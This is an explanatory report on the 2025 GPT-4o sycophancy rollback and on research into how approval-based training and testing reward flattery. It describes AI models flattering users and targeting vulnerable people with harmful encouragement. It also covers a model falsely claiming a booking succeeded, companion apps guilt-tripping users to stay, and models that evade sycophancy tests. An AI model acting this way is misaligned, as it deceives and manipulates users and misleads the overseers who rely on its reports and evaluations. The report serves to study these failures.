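OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The Times goes further, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an outside analysis, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI had trained a model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this predictor was too easy to exploit. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery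 that reward caused.

### The version called HH

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. They picked a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested those with some users. Four unnamed employees said that a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

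OpenAI's post-mortem confirms that users in the test seemed to like the new model, but it does not name HH or give the test's size, length or winning margin. The claim about daily return therefore comes only from the four employees. It is plausible, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team by then.

HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the Times that the team found HH off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

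In OpenAI's milder account, the model only felt slightly off. The company adds that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, because some were more concerned about tone and style. Either way, OpenAI had a favourable A/B test and an objection it could not quantify. It launched the update because test users responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Five days in April

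| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman announces improved "intelligence and personality" |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides that the model is not behaving as intended and changes its standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 April | The full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
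| Tuesday 29 April | All users are back on an older version |

Test users had liked HH, yet complaints began almost as soon as everyone had it, perhaps partly because people could now compare replies. In a small test, someone who hears that their idea is brilliant has little reason to suspect that everyone else hears the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts how, after the release, users on X and Reddit baited ChatGPT with absurd questions and shared the results. When one asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised.

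An A/B test assumes that the version one person gets does not affect how another person reacts to theirs. That assumption fails if praise loses its value once everyone knows how freely the assistant gives it. The complaints may also have come from a vocal minority whose tastes differed from the average test user's. The published evidence does not distinguish between these two explanations.

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that OpenAI described as more balanced. But Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

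GG was probably also the control in the A/B test, although OpenAI has not confirmed this. If so, the test compared one flattering model with another. An A/B test measures only the difference between versions, so each update in a series can look acceptable while the assistant becomes steadily more sycophantic.

### Training and choosing on the same signal

OpenAI gave user approval too much weight in training, then made a separate mistake by relying on approval to decide whether the trained model was good enough to release. Flattery raised the test score, so the test could not detect it as a problem.

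Suppose a version's approval score is the sum of the points it earns for useful answers and the points it earns for flattery:

| | Usefulness | Flattery | Measured approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 70 | 2 | 72 |
| Candidate with better answers | 73 | 2 | 75 |
| Candidate with more flattery | 69 | 8 | 77 |

The last candidate wins the test even though its answers are the least useful. A larger test would make the team more certain of the score of 77 but wouldn't show where the points came from. Adding daily return to the decision helps only if flattery doesn't also bring people back. HH reportedly won on both measures, which would have looked like independent confirmation.

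Meta's version 12 failed differently. Its reward model scored the new replies highly, but real users did not like them, so the A/B test exposed the error. At OpenAI, the people who pressed the thumbs buttons and the people in the test apparently both liked agreeable answers. Keeping some feedback out of training to check the model would help with Meta's problem, but it would not have helped OpenAI, because that feedback would have had the same bias.

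Choosing the candidate model with the highest approval can promote flattery even if training never rewards it. Suppose five candidates differ by chance in how much they flatter, and the correlation between flattery and approval across candidates is 0.5. The highest of five normally distributed approval scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen candidate will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations (0.5 × 1.16) more flattering than a typical candidate. This effect is modest, but it recurs with every update.

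This also bears on whether OpenAI meant to make ChatGPT harder to leave. Lambert argues that the episode was a training and evaluation error, and says that leading people who train model behaviour at AI companies are not thinking about retention at all. The Times reporting does not contradict him. If the company releases whichever candidate brings the most people back, it will end up with models that maximise retention, even if the people who train them ignore it.

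### What could have stopped the launch

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but nothing in the launch process measured it. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so OpenAI could have had one by 2025.

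For a simple check of this kind, a team could show the model the same weak business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own and sometimes as a stranger's, and measure how much more favourably it judges the plan when it is the user's. With a limit on that difference, HH could have failed before anyone counted its thumbs ratings. Lambert estimates that OpenAI looked at hundreds of signals before the release, and none of the quantitative ones showed the fault.

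The test results also lacked detail. OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests did not have the right signals to show sycophancy, and that it had not focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Lambert suggests the update may have been far better for most requests and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, an overall average could have favoured HH even if users had judged every answer accurately. Separate results for personal advice might have shown the problem, but only if the metric for those conversations was not approval.

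OpenAI promised several changes in its two statements:

| Promise | What it might have changed in April |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process | HH would have had a flattery score before release |
| Let problems with behaviour block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and despite a good A/B test | The testers' objection could have stopped HH |
| Add an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers | Users could have described the problem in words |
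| Give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback | Training would have rewarded momentary pleasure less |
| Announce even subtle updates and their known limitations | Users would have known what to look out for |

The second promise matters most because it changes who can block a launch. In April, the testers' doubts were one consideration among many, and the A/B result outweighed them. This promise is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since a launch that OpenAI blocks internally may never become public. Volunteers for an alpha phase would be unusually keen users, but a few clear complaints from them could still be useful. OpenAI did not say how it would measure long-term satisfaction or how long it would wait for the results.

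### User signals after the rollback

None of these promises removed user approval from training. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman told staff in a "code red" memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also reported the memo, citing an unnamed person.

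*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a longer extract from the Journal's report, which suggests that training on approval began well before the April update. People involved in the work said GPT-4o had learned from side-by-side choices that ChatGPT asked users to make millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". One unnamed person said it produced a "wow" bump in daily users. Others said some colleagues had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

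Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the comparison website previously called Chatbot Arena. A gap like that may mean that a model has become more pleasant to use in ways the internal tests miss. It may also mean that the model has learned what wins votes, so it is worth reading the winning answers before training further on the same signal.

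OpenAI says that after the rollback it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. It made GPT-5, released in August 2025, less agreeable by design, and later claimed to have cut sycophantic answers by more than two thirds (reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*). Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, citing declining traffic. The Decoder cites a Journal report that OpenAI officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

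The Journal interpreted the December memo as a call to rely more on user feedback. Altman's phrase could also mean filtering that feedback better, and the published extracts do not make clear which he meant. But his example of success was reaching the top of LM Arena, which also measures approval, so a high rank there would not show that OpenAI had brought flattery under control.

More evidence may come from legal proceedings. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT's agreeable design encourages misplaced trust. No court has established that claim, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

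### The defence of user feedback

In its post-mortem, OpenAI still describes user feedback as critical to its decisions and says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that it can make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

The rollback partly supports this defence. Within a weekend, users recognised a fault that the offline evaluations had missed, and OpenAI acted after two days of monitoring that included their feedback. Experts also cannot know what each of 500 million people needed from an answer. But the users whose complaints exposed the fault quoted particular replies and explained what was wrong with them, which they could not do with a thumbs rating.

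Even a thumbs down is ambiguous. One user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Someone who asked the same question in earnest might well give a thumbs down to an honest "no". Penalising that answer in training would teach the model to flatter, just as rewarding praise does. A thumbs down is a good reason to read the conversation, but a team needs other evidence before it treats the answer as a mistake.

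OpenAI could keep training on approval and still guard against flattery if it judged the finished model by a measure that flattery does not raise. In the shopping experiment described earlier, ratings after the purchase revealed a difference between the two chatbots that immediate ratings did not. A team might have to wait a year for comparable evidence about a business plan, so it also needs to test directly for sycophancy before launch.

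## Why do flattering answers score well?

People rate an answer on how it felt to read as well as how much it helped. Agreement and praise are pleasant, so a new version can gain approval without becoming more useful, as the GPT-4o update did. Researchers have since run experiments to measure how much flattery raises approval and how it harms the people who receive it.

### The approval model

A formula generalises the earlier example, in which approval was the sum of points for usefulness and points for flattery:

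measured approval = quality + b × agreeableness.

Quality is how well the answers serve the user. Agreeableness is how readily the assistant agrees with people and praises them, and b is the approval that one unit of agreeableness earns. If b is 0.8, a test of a frank version against a flattering one comes out like this:

| | Quality | Agreeableness | Measured approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank version | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
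| Flattering version | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |

The flattering version ships even though its answers are half as good. It wins whenever b times its extra agreeableness exceeds the quality it loses, which in this example means any loss of less than 0.8 units.

To measure b, a team needs an experiment that changes how agreeable the assistant is and keeps everything else the same.

### Why more candidates make the error larger

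Now suppose the team compares several candidates and ships the one with the highest approval. The candidates differ by chance in quality and in agreeableness, each with a standard deviation of one unit, and the two are unrelated. With b still at 0.8, the winner differs from a typical candidate by these amounts on average:

| Candidates compared | Gain in approval | Gain in quality | Overstatement |
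|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 2.39 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 3.21 | 1.96 | 1.25 |

With more candidates, one is more likely to be unusually flattering, and its score overstates its quality by more. GitHub tried nearly thirty models in one summer, so the lower rows of the table are realistic. Quality still rises down the table, so comparing candidates on approval is worth doing if flattery does no harm.

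In the two-version example, though, each unit of agreeableness lowered quality by half a unit. If that holds for every candidate, choosing on approval can make the assistant worse. If a candidate has underlying usefulness u and agreeableness g, its quality is u − 0.5g and its approval is u + 0.3g. Picking the candidate with the highest approval then lowers quality on average when the variance of g is more than 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times the variance of u. In standard deviations, candidates must differ about 2.6 times as much in agreeableness as in usefulness. That is unlikely among small variations on one model. It is more plausible once training has pushed some candidates towards flattery, because models learn praise much more easily than mathematics.

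### When the same signal trains the model

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens when a company trains a model on approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. β sets the weight of the reward relative to that penalty. In the ideal result, the trained model's probability of giving a reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add to 1.

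Suppose the starting model flatters in 20% of its replies, and that flattering replies earn a reward of 1.3 and frank ones 1.0, as in the example above. Then

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(0.3β).

Stronger training increases the effect of a small bias in the reward. With the reward gap fixed at 0.3, the share of flattering replies rises to 25% when β is 1, 53% when β is 5 and 83% when β is 10.

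A company can also use the reward without further training, by having the model write several replies and showing the user the highest-scoring one. If flattering replies always score higher, the user sees a flattering reply whenever at least one draft flatters. If each draft independently has a 20% chance of flattering, the probability of this with N drafts is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for four drafts and 97% for sixteen.

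Real rewards vary from reply to reply, so Shapira and colleagues give a more general condition. Training increases sycophancy exactly when the average of e^(β × reward), which gives the most weight to the highest rewards, is greater for sycophantic replies than for others. If a model never flatters before training, there is no sycophancy to amplify. The direction can also change as β grows, because strong training depends more on the few best-scoring replies than on the average one. In their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the gap predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

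Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into distorting users' beliefs or making personal decisions for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 32 replies to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of chosen replies that were harmful. This result fits the condition of Shapira and colleagues if the reward model scored harmful and harmless replies about equally. But Anthropic's users gave harmful conversations of this kind a thumbs up more often than average, so training directly on their ratings would probably have been riskier.

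### What flattery earned in experiments

The most direct evidence on b comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and registered their analysis plans in advance. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as leaving someone out of an event, and discussed it in a live chat. Half of them talked to a model that took their side and half to one that did not. Afterwards they answered questions on seven-point scales:

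| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic model (95% interval) | Would an ordinary A/B test record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | Yes, as ratings |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | Only with a survey |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) | Yes, as return visits |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | No |
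| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | No |

The flattering model did better on every outcome that a product team normally watches. The two outcomes that might have worried the team concern the user's life outside the chat, which the team's logs do not record.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Reading a sycophantic reply made them 62% and 43% more convinced that they were right, and 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of the letters admitted fault or apologised after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after frank advice. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor believing that the advice came from a person significantly changed these effects on judgment.

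The frank model in these experiments criticized what people had done. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in scores may therefore come from dislike of criticism. Two successive releases of a real assistant would also differ less than these two models did. People said whether they would use a model again, but nobody checked whether they later did.

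The sycophantic model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. When Cheng and colleagues gave eleven such models 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The frank model was less typical, and a company that shipped something like it would have to accept lower ratings.

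### Does the preference wear off?

People might like flattery less once they have heard the same praise a dozen times. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested this by following 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned most participants to have twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the same model, and left the rest without an AI. For the neutral version, another call to the model removed validating language from each reply before the user saw it. Cheng and colleagues lacked this neutral comparison.

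Session after session, people with the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, were in a better mood afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice than people with the neutral version. Of these measures, only feeling understood increased over time, and it increased faster with the sycophantic version. A three-week A/B test would therefore have favored the flattering version at least as strongly as a one-week test.

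At the end of the study, people with the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. The researchers had listed this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. Mood and helpfulness ratings did not show this difference.

The study can't show whether flattery brings people back by choice, because it paid participants for each session and gave them a bonus for finishing all twelve. It also used topics where the user was doing something questionable, such as neglecting sleep, which is where a sycophantic model differs most from a neutral one. The model kept no memory between conversations. A real assistant with memory could tailor its flattery to the person, and OpenAI's post-mortem reported that memory had made the effects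 of sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a general increase.

A shorter experiment in the same paper suggests that people were rewarding how the assistant made them feel. After one conversation, 391 people rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support, and 0.73 higher for making them feel valued. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was a negligible 0.07. A team could therefore ask users whether they learned anything they had not considered, instead of whether they were satisfied. Asking whether the conversation was "helpful" would be less useful, because people in the three-week study found flattery helpful.

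### People who want blunt answers

The public reaction to GPT-4o shows that plenty of people dislike flattery when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all written in the second half of 2025. Many users were tired of replies that opened by praising the question. One user who ran a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others posed as a different person, asked rival models the same thing or gave ChatGPT a sterner persona.

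Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to flattery, so their sample can't show how common such complaints are among all users. Some people on the forum valued the affirmation, particularly those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Users are also unreliable at spotting when a model has changed. One user remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and blamed later versions, although OpenAI released the update it had to withdraw in April.

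Preferences are also divided when people can compare versions directly. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions and pick the one they would continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance, but 45.4% preferred one of the others. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. An average approval score would favour flattery and hide the fact that nearly half of the users wanted something else.

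The approval model also assumes that each extra unit of agreeableness adds the same amount of approval, which may be wrong. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits, the default had no special instructions, a third was mildly sycophantic, and the strongly sycophantic version was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The researchers first measured how the versions behaved. They then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version, and 198 others each use one to get feedback on emails.

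| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% | Higher |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% | No significant difference from the default |

The objective version lost approval for being frank, but the strongly sycophantic version did not get clearly higher approval than the default. If approval levels off like this, making an already agreeable assistant more flattering might not improve its A/B test results, while making it franker would still worsen them. Testing would therefore tend to keep the assistant about as sycophantic as it already was.

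The levelling-off is uncertain because each version had only about 50 users in each study. If each person counts once, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation. An A/B test with a million users could detect a smaller advantage for flattery.

Obvious flattery may also be less effective than quiet agreement. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy increased participants' trust in the model's integrity, but by less when the model had a warm, human-like style, though the estimate of this difference only just reached significance. An assistant that both gushes and agrees may make people suspicious. If so, public complaints would push companies to remove the more noticeable gushing and leave the agreement. People often don't notice the agreement, and participants in those experiments frequently called the sycophantic models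 "objective" or "fair".

### Learning whom to flatter

If some users reward flattery and others punish it, a model can earn the most approval by treating the two groups differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training can produce this behavior without anyone intending it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

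In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Most gave a thumbs up to sensible advice, but 2% gave one to encouragement. Each user's description hinted at their character. After several rounds of training, the model encouraged the vulnerable 2% and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

An A/B test could easily miss such a change. If harmful encouragement rises by 40 percentage points among 2% of users and stays the same among the rest, the overall rate rises by only 0.8 points. Approval also rises, because the users who receive the encouragement like it.

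Williams and colleagues did not test on real users, and they deliberately designed feedback that a model could exploit. Their experiment shows that the behaviour is possible, not that any commercial assistant has learned it. The models are also old now. But the method needed only thumbs ratings and some information about each user, and companies have both.

### A separate measure of sycophancy

The most obvious remedy is to measure agreeableness directly and subtract it from approval. The measure can be imperfect. Suppose it detects a share k of the flattery, and the team deducts 0.8 points for each unit detected. The flattering version in the first example then scores 0.5 + 0.8(1 − k), and the frank version still scores 1.0, so the frank version scores higher if the measure detects more than 37.5% of the flattery.

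Researchers already have several tests of this kind. Naveed and Fain used one that describes the same dispute to a model from each side and measures how often the model tells both people that they are not at fault. At least one of those two verdicts is usually wrong, so researchers can score the test without deciding who was right. In other tests, researchers suggest a wrong answer to the model or challenge its correct answer.

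Each test measures a particular form of sycophancy and can miss others. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them. A test that counts agreement with the user's statement would classify this reply as disagreement, even though it tells the user what they would like to hear.

A model can mislead users by agreeing with them, even if everything it says is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths asked people to discover a hidden rule about numbers (they had to be even) with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot behaved like one instructed to give examples that fit the user's current guess. People who instead saw random examples of the true rule found it nearly five times as often (29.5%). A test for praise or false statements would not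 flag the chatbot's examples.

Another option is to ask users how sycophantic a chatbot seems. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) develops a questionnaire for this, starting from 30 statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It could detect the gushing that annoys people on Reddit, but it is less suited to detecting quiet agreement, since someone who thinks a flattering model is fair will give it a good score.

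Average scores can also miss manipulation that targets only some users. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on public sycophancy tests, and the one that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. The test prompts did not contain the hints that set off the behaviour. To catch it, a team would have to test the model on realistic conversations with different kinds of users and look at the worst group's score as well as the average.

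### Signals kept out of training

A company could stop training on approval and use it only to compare finished models. That would remove the amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe, but the company would still choose the model with the highest approval. With five models and b at 0.8, the winner's score would overstate its quality by 0.58 units.

Training on paid raters' choices instead of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings offers some protection. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge a reply, so it can't learn to target particular people, though it can still learn whatever flatters raters on average.

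Removing bad examples from the feedback does not reliably prevent harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues had another model discard harmful conversations before training. In a setting where a booking tool kept failing, the original training had taught the assistant to claim that it had booked the trip. With the filter, the assistant stopped lying but started talking users out of travelling, because the filter had removed only the behaviour it could recognise and the incentive remained.

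The sycophancy test itself may be the most important signal to keep out of training. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell, even when those examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, however, so a team that relied on them would have thought the problem was solved. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement during training just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. This penalty would need a separate check for the same reason, and it would not reduce the sycophancy the starting model already has. It also depends on knowing when the user's belief is false, because an assistant should agree with people who are right.

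### Delayed outcomes

Waiting before asking for a rating worked in the shopping experiment described earlier because buyers had by then discovered what they had bought. But after a dispute with a friend, someone who never apologises doesn't find out how the friend would have responded, and may still be grateful for the advice a year later.

A delayed rating also misses harm that users never recognise, as the ratings of Claude conversations showed. In the very rare cases that Sharma and colleagues found, some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most still held those beliefs.

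A team could ask users about events instead of opinions. Three weeks after conversations about a conflict, it could ask users of both versions whether they had spoken to the other person since and whether the dispute was over. A difference between the groups would show that the version people used had affected their lives. The team would still have to judge whether the effect was good, because some people should not apologise and some relationships should end.

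### Warnings and a choice of style

Companies could also leave the assistant as it is and warn people about its sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic model. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Adding that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust in the model's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations and willingness to return by 0.15.

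The warning did not reliably make people less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends. The study was large enough to rule out a big benefit, but not a small one of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. A change in approval, in either direction, is therefore not evidence of less harm or better advice. A team that A/B tested the warning banner would see ratings and return visits fall, and could wrongly conclude that users had become more careful.

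Letting people choose between a blunt and an agreeable style would help those who are tired of praise and give the team cleaner evidence about what different users want. But in the three-week study's companion experiment, most people given a choice after trying all three versions picked the sycophantic one, and a blunt setting would not protect users who make that choice.

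## Does more use mean users are better off?

One argument for using return visits or time spent as the decision metric is that adults know their own interests, so whatever they keep coming back to must be doing them some good. A company can use the same argument to defend shipping a flattering version that most people choose. An A/B test on usage can't check whether people benefit, so researchers have had to run separate trials.

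### What a choice reveals

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what benefits people from how they behave. Its main strength is that users know far more than a product team about what else they could be doing with their time. OpenAI makes the same inference when it treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it, but the guest hoped the host would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. The bowl is empty in both cases, so the host needs to know something about the food to choose well.

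Others argue that adults should be free to choose for themselves, whether or not the choice is good for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI employees disagreed around 2020 over Replika, an app that used the company's models to offer AI friends and partners. Some thought it too risky to allow, while others said that adults should be able to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Freedom of choice is a good reason to let people have a product, but it doesn't make usage a good metric for whether they are better off.

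Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes a position between these views. It accepts reliance on the assistant that the person "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and then supplying it is fine. The case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. The user still decides what is good for them, but their considered view counts for more than what they do in the moment.

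### A user in two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues model the potato chip example by giving each user an impulsive side, system 1, and a reflective side, system 2, whose preferences count as the user's real ones. They designed the model for feeds of posts and videos, but an "item" could equally be one more exchange with an assistant.

While the reflective side is interested, each item gives it an average value of v. The user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive side keeps the user there for another one with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The expected length of a session and its expected net benefit are

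length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective side keeps the user away altogether. Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.5:

| Version | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More useful | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Much more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

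The second and third versions both lengthen sessions by 30%, so a test on session length would score them equally, even though one makes the user better off and the other removes more than half of the benefit.

Return visits don't separate the two versions either. In this model, people come back as long as a visit has a positive net benefit, and both versions meet that condition. Return visits are therefore evidence that users get some value from the product, but not that the new version is better than the old one. Retention falls only when p passes 5/6 and the net benefit reaches zero. If a company made its assistant slightly harder to stop using with each release, engagement would climb steadily until users suddenly left.

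In this model, engaging products can still be good for users, because content that appeals to the impulsive side may also be more valuable to the reflective side. If v rises by 0.4 for each unit of p, the net benefit in this example goes from 5 to 6 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 5 at 0.75, while session length rises throughout. A little moreishness helps the user here, but the team couldn't tell from session length alone when to stop adding it.

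The model assumes that users know in advance how much they will get out of a visit, and that past use doesn't change what they want later. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the second assumption separates moreishness from addiction. If either assumption fails, people may keep returning to something that leaves them worse off.

### Staying longer without enjoying it

Some companion apps try to keep users talking after they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with an app's character and then said it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, hints about something the user would miss, or other tactics to get the user to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. None of the replies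 from the sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for wellbeing, used these tactics.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people in the chat longer. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. After the plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After the reply "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After the other four replies, they stayed for 42 to 63 seconds.

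In the statistical analysis, curiosity and anger explained some of the extra use, but enjoyment explained none. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite to the chatbot.

Part of the difference reflects ordinary conversation, since a promise of "one more thing" invites an answer in a way that a plain farewell doesn't. The experiment also covered only a single session. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, so a long enough test might show lower retention. A one-week test would probably show an increase in messages or time spent.

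### Wanting more and liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether use changes what people want. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how much they used humour, claims of feelings and personal disclosures to form a relationship with the user. The researchers set the strength of this behaviour, on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1, by adding an adjustable amount of a "steering vector" to the model's internal activations.

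Participants rated most outcomes from 0 to 100. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
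| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warmer versions lost nearly two-thirds of their initial advantage in engagement, while sadness at the end of conversations increased. Warmth made people want more of the model's company but had no detectable effect on their health. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

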